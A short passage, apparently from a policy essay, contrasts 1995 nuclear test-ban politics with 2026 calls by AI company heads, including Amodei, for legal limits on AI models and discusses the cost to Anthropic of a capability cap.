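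The politics are also the reverse of those in 1995, when Clinton wanted a ban and had to win over his laboratories. In 2026 the heads of the AI companies are asking for legal limits, and Washington has not acted. Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply, so his support depends on limits for his competitors as well.

The government would also find it harder to compensate the companies for accepting a cap. A few billion dollars a year largely satisfied the weapons laboratories. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, from investors who presumably expect it to keep producing better models. Amodei called even the six-week delay "very substantial", and a permanent cap would cost the company far more.
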